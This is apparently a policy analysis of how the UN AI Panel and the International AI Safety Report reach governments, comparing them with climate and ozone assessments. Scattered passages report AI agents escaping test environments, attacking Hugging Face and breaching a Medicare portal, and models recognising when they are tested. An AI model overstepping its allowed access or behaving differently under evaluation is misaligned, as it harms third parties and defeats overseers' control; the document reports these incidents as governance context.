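The two assessments overlap heavily on the subjects with the highest stakes, including cyberattacks, biological misuse, loss of control, jobs and the limits of safety tests, and many of the same studies are relevant to both. Officials already have too many AI meetings to follow, and a small foreign ministry may have one person to cover the meetings and both assessments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in 2026 that included a G7 summit with AI executives and the UN's first Global Dialogue.

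The timing of the reports could make this worse in 2027. Every edition of the Safety Report so far has come out shortly before an international AI summit. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Panel's annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May. If both teams follow their usual practice, governments will receive two long assessments with the same chair within weeks of each other.

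The connection between the two reports is also easy to miss. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites both in a single footnote, but a reader would not learn from it that the reports share a chair or that one drew on the other.

One argument for keeping both is that they can divide the work as Bengio's team proposed, with the Safety Report examining frontier risks in detail and the Panel covering the wider effects on society. Governments would also still have one assessment if the General Assembly decided not to continue the Panel or a British government lost interest in the Safety Report. And when the two groups read the same evidence differently, as they did on jobs, governments learn that the question is still open.

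The division works fairly well for subjects such as languages, schools and the environment. It has already failed for loss of control, which is central to the Safety Report and was the subject of the Panel's first thematic brief. The brief in effect updated the February findings after the Hugging Face incident, as a Key Update would have done.

The Panel could avoid the overlap by leaving frontier risks to the Safety Report and citing it. That would save time, but the UN's findings on the most dangerous uses of AI would then depend on a document that Britain hosts and on which 164 of the UN's 193 members have no nominee. Few developing countries would accept this after arguing for a body of their own. More realistically, the two teams could agree that one reports in winter and the other in summer, and the Panel could state which of its findings come from the Safety Report.

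### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus recommends research priorities to governments and other funders, whereas these assessments summarize for governments what researchers already know. Its lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the Safety Report. It is easy to confuse with the assessments because many of the same people worked on it. Casper and Mindermann have both worked on the Safety Report, Bengio sits on the Consensus's steering committee, and the Panel member Leslie Teo is a contributor.

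It grew out of a conference that Singapore organised on 18 and 19 May 2026, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, the Chinese developers missing from the Safety Report's list of reviewers. Agreement was probably easier to reach, because rival companies lose little by admitting that a problem deserves more research.

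Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann build on this finding and make it a priority to develop tests that work even when the model recognises them. They also make society's ability to withstand failures and misuse one of their four main research areas, because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough.

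A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's agents had a route to the internet that their tests did not require, and two months after the conference they used it to attack Hugging Face. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Giving companies stronger reasons to use those methods will do more to prevent such incidents than further research will.

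## How the findings reach governments: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Panel's findings reach governments by two formal routes since, unlike the International AI Safety Report, the Panel does not have government nominees read its drafts. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel presents its work at every session of the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

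### Mandate and format

The General Assembly created the Dialogue to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Governments also wanted it to help AI serve development and to narrow digital divides. The mandate does not commit them to act. The Dialogue's main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not have to endorse.

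Some people hoped the Dialogue would do more. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a global roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. India's minister told the Geneva meeting that it was "a deciding forum", but it took no decisions. The looser format makes it easier for governments that disagree to attend. But *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), also from the Center, points out that a forum with every country in it struggles to go beyond the minimum they all accept.

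The programme combined speeches by governments, sessions for companies and civil society, and discussions on four themes. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists the themes as AI's effects on society, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), with over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries, probably because it counted everyone who had registered.

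Even by the lower figure, the Dialogue reached countries that earlier efforts had missed. The UN's Advisory Body had counted 118 countries in none of seven major AI initiatives, which leaves 75 in at least one. If all 75 came to Geneva, about 88 of the other 118 must have come too.

### One hour for the report

The organisers gave the Panel an hour on the first morning, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Bengio and Ressa spoke first, followed by one member from each of the seven working groups. Ressa told delegates that the report was "on your chair" and invited them to argue with the evidence. They could not do so in that session because the government speeches began as soon as the presentation ended. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day, records no questions to the Panel. Governments had questioned the co-chairs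 in June, before they could read the report.

The speakers were sometimes more careful than the report's executive summary. Joëlle Barral, for example, gave the correct figure for automated laboratories, which the summary had exaggerated.

Barral also praised AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without mentioning in her speech that her employer, Google DeepMind, developed it. Song Haitao, who presented the findings on governance, spoke in Chinese. If the interpretation and transcript are accurate, he said that China's cooperation with the UN had empowered developing countries. AlphaFold deserves the praise, and China does run training programmes for other countries, but listeners could have mistaken the remark about China for one of the Panel's findings.

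### What governments said about the report

Each government had three minutes to speak, and groups of states and heads of government had five, after which the organisers switched off the microphone. Most speakers spent much of their time on their own country's AI plans. The table draws on the transcript of the first day and on the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, which covers the second day.

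| Speaker | On the Panel or its report | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| G77 and China, the bloc of developing countries | The report confirms concerns they have long raised | Pay for skills, infrastructure and technology transfer |
| European Union | The findings have already contributed to the Dialogue | Base governance on facts and evidence |
| United Kingdom | The Panel can give all countries a shared understanding of AI | Put existing principles into practice |
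| Lesotho | The report rightly stresses policy choices | Build capacity and keep AI open |
| China | Not mentioned | All countries have an equal right to develop AI |
| India | Not mentioned | Close the capacity gaps first |
| Russia | Not mentioned | Russia will share its AI experience |
| United States | Not mentioned | Rely on voluntary cooperation with industry |

Governments mostly drew on the parts of the report that supported their existing positions. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the G77 and China, accurately described its findings on the concentration of computing power and expertise. Her time ran out just as she returned to the Panel's future work, and she had not mentioned the report's warnings about AI agents or cyberattacks. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, made similar requests for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st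 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

The minister of Spain, one of the Panel's donors, came closer to the Panel's central warning when he said that the speed of AI was multiplying cyber risks, biological risks and risks to democracy, and that science gave governments a very narrow window to act.

The silence of the United States and China on the findings matters most, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. China's silence is easier to explain, since the developing countries' statement, also made on its behalf, had welcomed the findings. According to the United Nations transcript, the American representative said that industry knows the state and direction of AI and that government does not. The UN's Advisory Body had proposed a panel to narrow that gap. The United States instead proposes that governments work with the companies voluntarily, which leaves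 less need for a panel.

A government's failure to mention a report in a three-minute speech is weak evidence that it rejects the report. Governments could also submit written statements, and several could not speak because the session ran out of time.

### Whether five days were enough

The Panel published its report on a Wednesday and the Dialogue opened the following Monday, so delegations had two full working days between the two. According to the United Nations, António Guterres said at the launch that the report was going to every government that morning. But the full text was available only in English and French, and a minister's speech often needs approval from several offices.

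Delegations used the main findings. Lesotho, which has no large AI industry, picked out the point that AI's effects depend on policy as well as technology. Saudi Arabia's minister said that two countries held 90% of computing power, which matches the Panel's figures for the United States and China, although he gave no source.

None of the speakers in the table challenged a finding or discussed the evidence behind one. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, opened the meeting by saying that a reported 96% of deepfakes target women and girls, while the Panel's report puts the share at 99% of deepfake videos. The difference is small, but a shared evidence base is supposed to prevent such discrepancies.

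Five days was therefore enough time to quote the report but not to examine it, and far too little for it to shape the meeting, because the organisers had already settled the four themes and collected about 1,500 written contributions. IT-Online reported that more than 500 of these contributions asked for the process to continue after July.

### What the summary kept

Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, repeated the Panel's main message in his closing speech. He told delegates that capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to verify and govern them. He and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published their 18-page summary on 8 September, nine weeks later. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

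- AI holds great promise for development if countries build capacity and do not just gain access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, so countries need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of AI's life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The Panel's report supports the first three points, and the fourth is a political judgement. None of the four mentions the gap between capabilities and safeguards, the control of AI agents or independent testing of models, which are the subjects of the Panel's most serious warnings. Within days of the closing session, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

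Tammsaar's speech shows that the co-chairs had noticed the warning. Their four points listed areas of agreement, and few of the governments in the table had talked about controlling AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs as also acknowledging that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Still, an official who read only the four points would think the meeting had been mainly about development and rights.

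### From governments back to the Panel

Governments have no formal procedure for giving the Panel work. They can only say what they want from it at the Dialogue or in the General Assembly, and the Panel's members decide whether to do it.

The Panel's choice of subjects since July does not clearly show political influence. In Geneva, the developing countries made capacity building their top priority. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes cooperation on capacity building, wanted the Dialogue to assess the gaps in countries' capabilities. In November the Panel published a thematic brief on capacity building. It may have been responding to those requests, but it had already covered the problem in July and could have chosen the subject anyway.

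Neither of the first two briefs is about children, however, which suggests that governments did not dictate the subjects. Child safety would have been an obvious choice if they had. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it stood out among the themes that the Dialogue's co-chairs highlighted. Ressa had also said at the July launch that the Panel's members had discussed a brief on children.

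The risk is that governments could influence the science through the questions they request, without changing any findings. They would find it easier to agree to ask about farming or languages than about whether companies can control their most advanced models. The Panel's members have time for only a few briefs a year, so each request they accept may leave no time for a subject that no government wants to raise.

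But ministers know which decisions they face and have little reason to read an assessment that ignores those decisions. Requests for briefs would do less harm if the Panel published each one with its reasons for accepting or declining it. Readers could then see who had asked for a brief and which subjects the Panel had passed over.

### How climate science reaches negotiators

In climate policy, governments openly ask for particular reports. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the IPCC published its report in 2018. Although governments had requested the report, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" it at that year's climate conference.

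Climate negotiators also have to use the science. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years, using IPCC reports among other evidence, and must then submit new national targets. At the first review, in 2023, they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. Each country sets its own target and cannot be fined for choosing a weak one, but the target is due at a fixed time and anyone can compare it with the science.

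AI has no such treaty, so a government that ignores the Panel breaks no rule. However, governments adopted the Paris Agreement 27 years after they created the IPCC, and the AI Panel's members have been in office for less than a year.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Panel's first full annual report should inform the meeting, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

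Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation explains that they must also lead talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. It will probably not be binding, but governments will have to agree on it, whereas the Geneva summary did not need their agreement.

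This makes the timing of the Panel's report more important. If the Panel again publishes five days before the meeting, governments may have done much of their negotiating without it. The Panel has to present its report at the Dialogue, but it could publish the text in March, giving delegations about two months to read it and prepare questions. That would leave less time for writing and outside review. The two thematic briefs are already available to negotiators, and the September one covers loss of control, which the four points of agreement left out.

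The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO coordinated the Dialogue's Geneva meeting, but Amandeep Singh Gill told delegates there that his office would take over for the New York meeting. His office already runs the Panel's secretariat, so it will support both the scientists who write the report and the diplomats who respond to it. It can coordinate the two timetables more easily than separate offices could, but the separation of science from politics that Bengio has defended will be harder to maintain if the same officials serve both groups.

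## What effect the assessments have had on national policy

Ministers quoted the Panel's findings in Geneva, but this doesn't show that their governments acted on them. The best-documented link between either assessment and a law is in California, where a state working group drew on the International AI Safety Report before legislators regulated frontier developers. The most prominent national decision of late 2026, an accord between the White House and six AI companies, followed a series of security incidents and shows little sign of influence from either assessment.

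### Telling influence from attention

An assessment influences national policy if a law, regulator or official strategy cites it, adopts its terms or changes because of it. Each of these can be strong or weak evidence of influence.

| Evidence | Strong example | Weak example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A regulator relies on a finding to set a rule | A strategy lists the report in a footnote |
| Terms | A law uses a definition found only in the assessment | A law uses a phrase that was already common |
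| Change of course | A government reverses a decision and gives a finding as its reason | A government and the experts react to the same event |

Assessments matter most when they change what a government does, but this effect is also the hardest to prove. An official who reads a report and quietly drops a bad proposal leaves no record, so the public evidence probably understates the assessments' influence. Dates can rule out some claims of influence. For example, European legislators had settled the text of the EU's AI Act before the interim Safety Report came out in May 2024, so the report cannot have shaped it.

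Wording shared by a law and the Panel's work does not necessarily show that the Panel influenced the law. Eryk Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, expects policies informed by the Panel's definition of AI to inherit its "blind spot" about human responsibility. But much of that definition repeats one from the OECD, which the EU had already put into law. A new statute that described AI as inferring outputs from inputs would therefore not show the Panel's influence, though one that said AI systems "perceive, learn and act" would be better evidence of it.

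Terms can also pass from regulators to experts. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Panel's later definition is very similar.

The UN Advisory Body's count of 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives reappears in the Panel's report, in Fudan University's commentary and, by way of the World Economic Forum, in AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. None of these is a government policy, so the figure's spread does not show that it has affected any government decision.

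In Geneva, according to Brookings, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The Panel had recommended neither, so a government that adopted either measure would be following Guterres rather than the Panel.

### The White House accord of 29 September

President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

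- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

Neither assessment appears in the accord text published in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That text includes all four layers and a closing passage on possible future laws.

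The accord's design also seems to come from outside the Panel's work. Large public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Panel had drawn its comparisons from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. The choice of model matters because a government agency must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, whereas a company hires its own auditor.

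One clause does match the Panel's concerns. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Mascellino connects this clause to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had escaped their test environments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also mentions developers' own calls to slow down.

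The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident eight days before the accord was signed, so the brief may have added a little to the pressure. But the companies had themselves disclosed the incidents, and the White House did not depend on the UN for that information. The incidents most likely prompted both the brief and the accord.

The accord still leaves safety largely to the developers' goodwill, which the Panel had warned about in July. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation the official American response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Trump's explanation, Duball reports, was that outsiders find it hard to get into these models because "they're very complex". That is true, but it is also a reason to want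 skilled evaluators who are independent of the companies.

Later, on 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before those standards are ready.

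Those standards will be a better test of influence than the accord, which is only a page long without the signatures. The people writing the standards will have to decide which controls work and how an auditor could check that they do, and the Safety Report's chapter on managing risks could help them. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Its members could use either assessment if they were willing to do so publicly.

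Congress currently finds reports even less useful. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals that the House's own AI task force had published less than two years earlier, in December 2024. He also said that consensus was "elusive", which may be the bigger obstacle, since legislators who agreed on the aim could update an old report.

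The administration twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models in about five weeks up to mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It therefore has ways of learning about dangerous models that do not depend on the UN.

### Why the United States opposes the Panel

The American government objected to the Panel in February 2026, before the Panel had published anything. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the General Assembly that the Panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

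The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that she first raised sovereignty, then urged the organisation to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports her position alongside Trump's domestic policy of minimal regulation.

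The objection is wrong about the Panel itself, which cannot regulate or dictate anything and which governments had barred from prescribing policy. It is more reasonable as a prediction of what other governments want from the Panel. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and recalled the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks". Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, said AI requires governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". A government that wants no international rules on AI could fairly conclude that many supporters see the Panel as a step towards them.

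Other speakers defended the Panel on narrower grounds. The European Union's speaker asked the experts to stay independent, and Britain's said that governments would need to trust the Panel before they used its reports widely. China's representative wanted capacity building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. Guterres had argued that the Panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. This gives poorer countries a good reason to support the Panel, but it has little appeal for a government that wants to protect its lead in AI.

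Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves room for a later change of mind. For now, American officials have a political reason not to cite the Panel even when they find its work useful. Tests that look for citations could therefore miss some of the Panel's influence in Washington.

### California's law

US states also make policy, and California is home to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI, arguing that regulation should be based on firmer evidence, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report and uses its three categories of risk.

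Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, a year before the White House accord. The act requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and unlike the accord, it carries fines. The legislature credited the working group in the law's opening findings.

The Safety Report influenced California's law indirectly. The working group cited it and legislators relied on the working group, but the group had many other sources, and the governor was already looking for a bill he could sign. The Safety Report probably helped legislators treat risks such as loss of control as a respectable subject for a law. It is impossible to know whether California would have passed much the same law without the report.

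Ideas also pass between these projects through the people who work on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment of how California is putting the law into practice. Its co-authors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Safety Report, and Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked on the California report. An adviser who has spent a year reviewing the evidence for an assessment can answer a legislator's question in a meeting, which is often more useful than the report itself.

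The assessments may also come to influence policy through the courts. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs do not accept the agents' autonomy as a defence. Judges will need to understand what the agents did and whether the company could have prevented it. The Panel's September brief covers both questions, though the accounts by METR and OpenAI are more direct sources.

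### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's strongest link to the Safety Report is also the people involved. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers four risks from the most advanced models, all of which also appear in the Safety Report: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Bengio chaired the group that drafted the part on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first Safety Report. Because they worked on both documents, nobody can tell whether the report influenced the code or both simply reflect the same experts' views.

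European policy has also changed for reasons unrelated to new science. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards were late and companies had complained about the burden.

In its *EU Statement* (2026) to the co-chairs in June, the European Union was still asking how governments "should use" the UN Panel's findings. It also suggested nine subjects for briefs, from AI and the environment to malicious use by people outside governments. The EU clearly wants to use the Panel's work, but such a broad question suggests that it did not yet know which decision it needed help with.

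Britain commissions the Safety Report and supplies much of its secretariat, but this did not make ministers act on the evidence any faster. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. It had still not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025, after receiving an interim report, a full edition and two updates.

National policy may even have influenced the assessments. In February 2025, weeks after the first full edition of the Safety Report came out, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. The next edition dropped bias as a main subject. Bengio's team had a good reason of its own for the change, which was to complement the UN Panel, so the timing may be a coincidence. The case still shows why a sponsor's policy can be poor evidence of an assessment's influence.

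In China, a standards committee warned of losing control over AI in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, four months after the interim Safety Report. The framework described systems that become self-aware and try to seize power from humans. The Safety Report is much more cautious, so the committee probably took the idea from the wider debate. China has supported the Panel as an institution and asked it to concentrate on capacity building, but this doesn't show whether the Panel's findings affect rules for Chinese companies.

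### What Trump and Xi agreed on

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control".

China had already used that phrase, which resembles the language of the two assessments, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, before either of them existed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Panel could not have contributed a finding on military AI, because its mandate excludes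 it. A closer precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States announced a channel for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. This channel is closer to the Panel's September brief, which gave governments an argument for sharing incident reports. But the two governments had little need of an assessment to think of it, because they had just watched AI agents break out of a test and attack another company, and they had set up similar channels for military accidents long before.

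### Two assessments that changed policy

Climate and ozone science show what strong influence looks like. In October 2018 the IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5°C*. It found that limiting warming to that level, with little or no overshoot, would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. (Net zero means removing as much from the air as people still emit.)

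A week later, the British government and its Scottish and Welsh counterparts asked the Climate Change Committee, an official advisory body, whether the country needed to change its target of cutting greenhouse gases by 80% by 2050. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. In under nine months, the government had adopted the assessment's term, "net zero", and cited the assessment as the reason for a new target. Protests and a departing prime minister who wanted a legacy also helped.

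New Zealand took its methane target directly from an IPCC report. The report's scenarios had farm methane emissions falling by 24% to 47% by 2050, and New Zealand put the same range into law in 2019, with a different starting year. In 2025 its government announced a weaker target of 14% to 24%.

The ozone assessments affected policy more directly. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty also required them to review its limits at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. The first assessments were made in 1989, and at a meeting in London the next year, countries agreed to stop using the main CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

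Two features of the treaty made this quick. Countries could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and the new limits bound every member without a new treaty. Engineers from industry also served on the panel that judged which substitutes worked, so governments knew what a faster schedule would cost. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes and had already announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a scientific panel reported on the damage.

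| | IPCC's 1.5°C report | Ozone assessments | AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that could become a target | Net zero around 2050 | Effect of each phase-out date on the ozone layer | No agreed measure of how far safeguards lag |
| Decision already due | New national targets under the Paris Agreement | Treaty review at least every four years | A yearly Dialogue that takes no decisions |
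| Source of data | Governments report emissions | Governments report production and trade | Companies largely choose what to disclose |
| Who turns findings into policy | National advisers, such as Britain's committee | Treaty members, with a technical and economic panel | Nobody in particular |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Panel, whose first report was only five months old in early December 2026. Britain took longer than that to change its climate target, even though it already had a law and an advisory committee in place. Lack of time is less of an excuse for the Safety Report, whose interim version was already two and a half years old.

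### Why governments can ignore the AI assessments

Neither assessment is binding, and governments do not have to respond to either. British ministers must reply to the Climate Change Committee's progress reports, so when they reject its advice they have to say why. A similar duty to reply to the Panel would create a public record of which findings each government accepts, without committing any government to a policy. The General Assembly could ask for such replies without making them compulsory.

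The lack of access to company data weakens the assessments in the countries where they could matter most. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some frontier models before their release, and American agencies can ask the companies directly, so officials in both countries may already know what the Panel reports. The White House accord may do little to change this, because the new auditors will report to a committee of each company's board, and the Panel cannot use their results unless the companies publish them.

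Relying on published research also makes the assessments late. Researchers must study a system, write up the results and publish them before the experts can assess them, while politicians tend to act in the weeks after something goes wrong. Australia's government, for example, planned a crackdown on AI after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia had access to scientific advice through its nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but the breach gave its ministers a reason to act at once. An assessment is more useful at such a moment if an official has already read it.

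Because the Panel is barred from making recommendations, others are making them instead. Axios reports that by mid-July the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published detailed views on regulation, with "remarkably similar prescriptions". For a minister who accepts that safeguards are falling behind and wants to know what to do, the Panel can describe the options and their likely effects, but the companies can offer a plan. Britain solves this problem in climate policy through its Climate Change Committee, which can recommend a target while the IPCC stays neutral. Few countries have an equivalent body for AI.

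Most governments have little power over frontier developers, because nearly all of the leading ones are in the United States and China. Even if 150 governments changed their policies on model testing because of the Panel, OpenAI's tests might not change. The EU and California are partial exceptions, the EU because companies want to sell there. Persuading a few regulators in the jurisdictions that do have power over these developers would therefore be enough for an assessment to have a large effect on frontier AI.

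These limits reinforce each other. If companies had to share data, for instance, experts could measure how well safeguards work, and governments could then set a target for improving them. Giving the Panel more public prominence would not make either step possible.

### Are the main users states with little expertise?

Many of the Panel's supporters think it will help most where governments know least about AI. Fudan University's commentary argues that a UN assessment can narrow the information gap for countries short of computing power, data and skilled people. A ministry with no AI specialists can learn a great deal from a free report by 40 experts, though a country with its own testing institute may learn almost nothing from it.

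A report's value to a government is roughly the chance that it changes a decision multiplied by how much that decision matters. A small country may be likely to use a report in deciding, for example, which chatbot to allow in its clinics, where a wrong answer in a local language could hurt patients. A report is unlikely to change a decision by the United States about testing frontier models, but that decision could affect everyone. Both kinds of influence are worth having, and counting the countries that use a report would not distinguish between them.

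The climate precedent is evidence against the supporters' view. Britain and New Zealand used the 1.5°C report quickly because they already had experts who could turn a global finding into a national target. Countries without such experts need assessments more but find them harder to use. The Panel also rarely says what a finding means for a particular country.

Developing countries made good use of ozone science with help from the Montreal Protocol's fund, which paid for small ozone offices in their governments, including staff salaries. The staff tracked imports of ozone-depleting chemicals and helped companies replace them. In 2024, governments declined to commit to a global fund for AI that might have done something similar.

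Timing also affects how much the Panel can influence these countries. Kenya published its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025, more than a year before the Panel's first report. The Panel can still influence how Kenya carries out that strategy, but may not be able to influence the strategy's aims until Kenya writes the next one. Early effects should be easier to find in countries that are only now writing a strategy, especially if they adopt something as specific as the November brief's proposal to test AI systems with questions from native speakers.

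Fudan's commentary warns that without computing power, data and places to test models, many countries will struggle to move from using AI to influencing it. A health ministry can learn from an assessment that a chatbot may give dangerous advice in Tigrinya, but it still needs someone who speaks the language, has a few weeks to test the product and can refuse to buy it.
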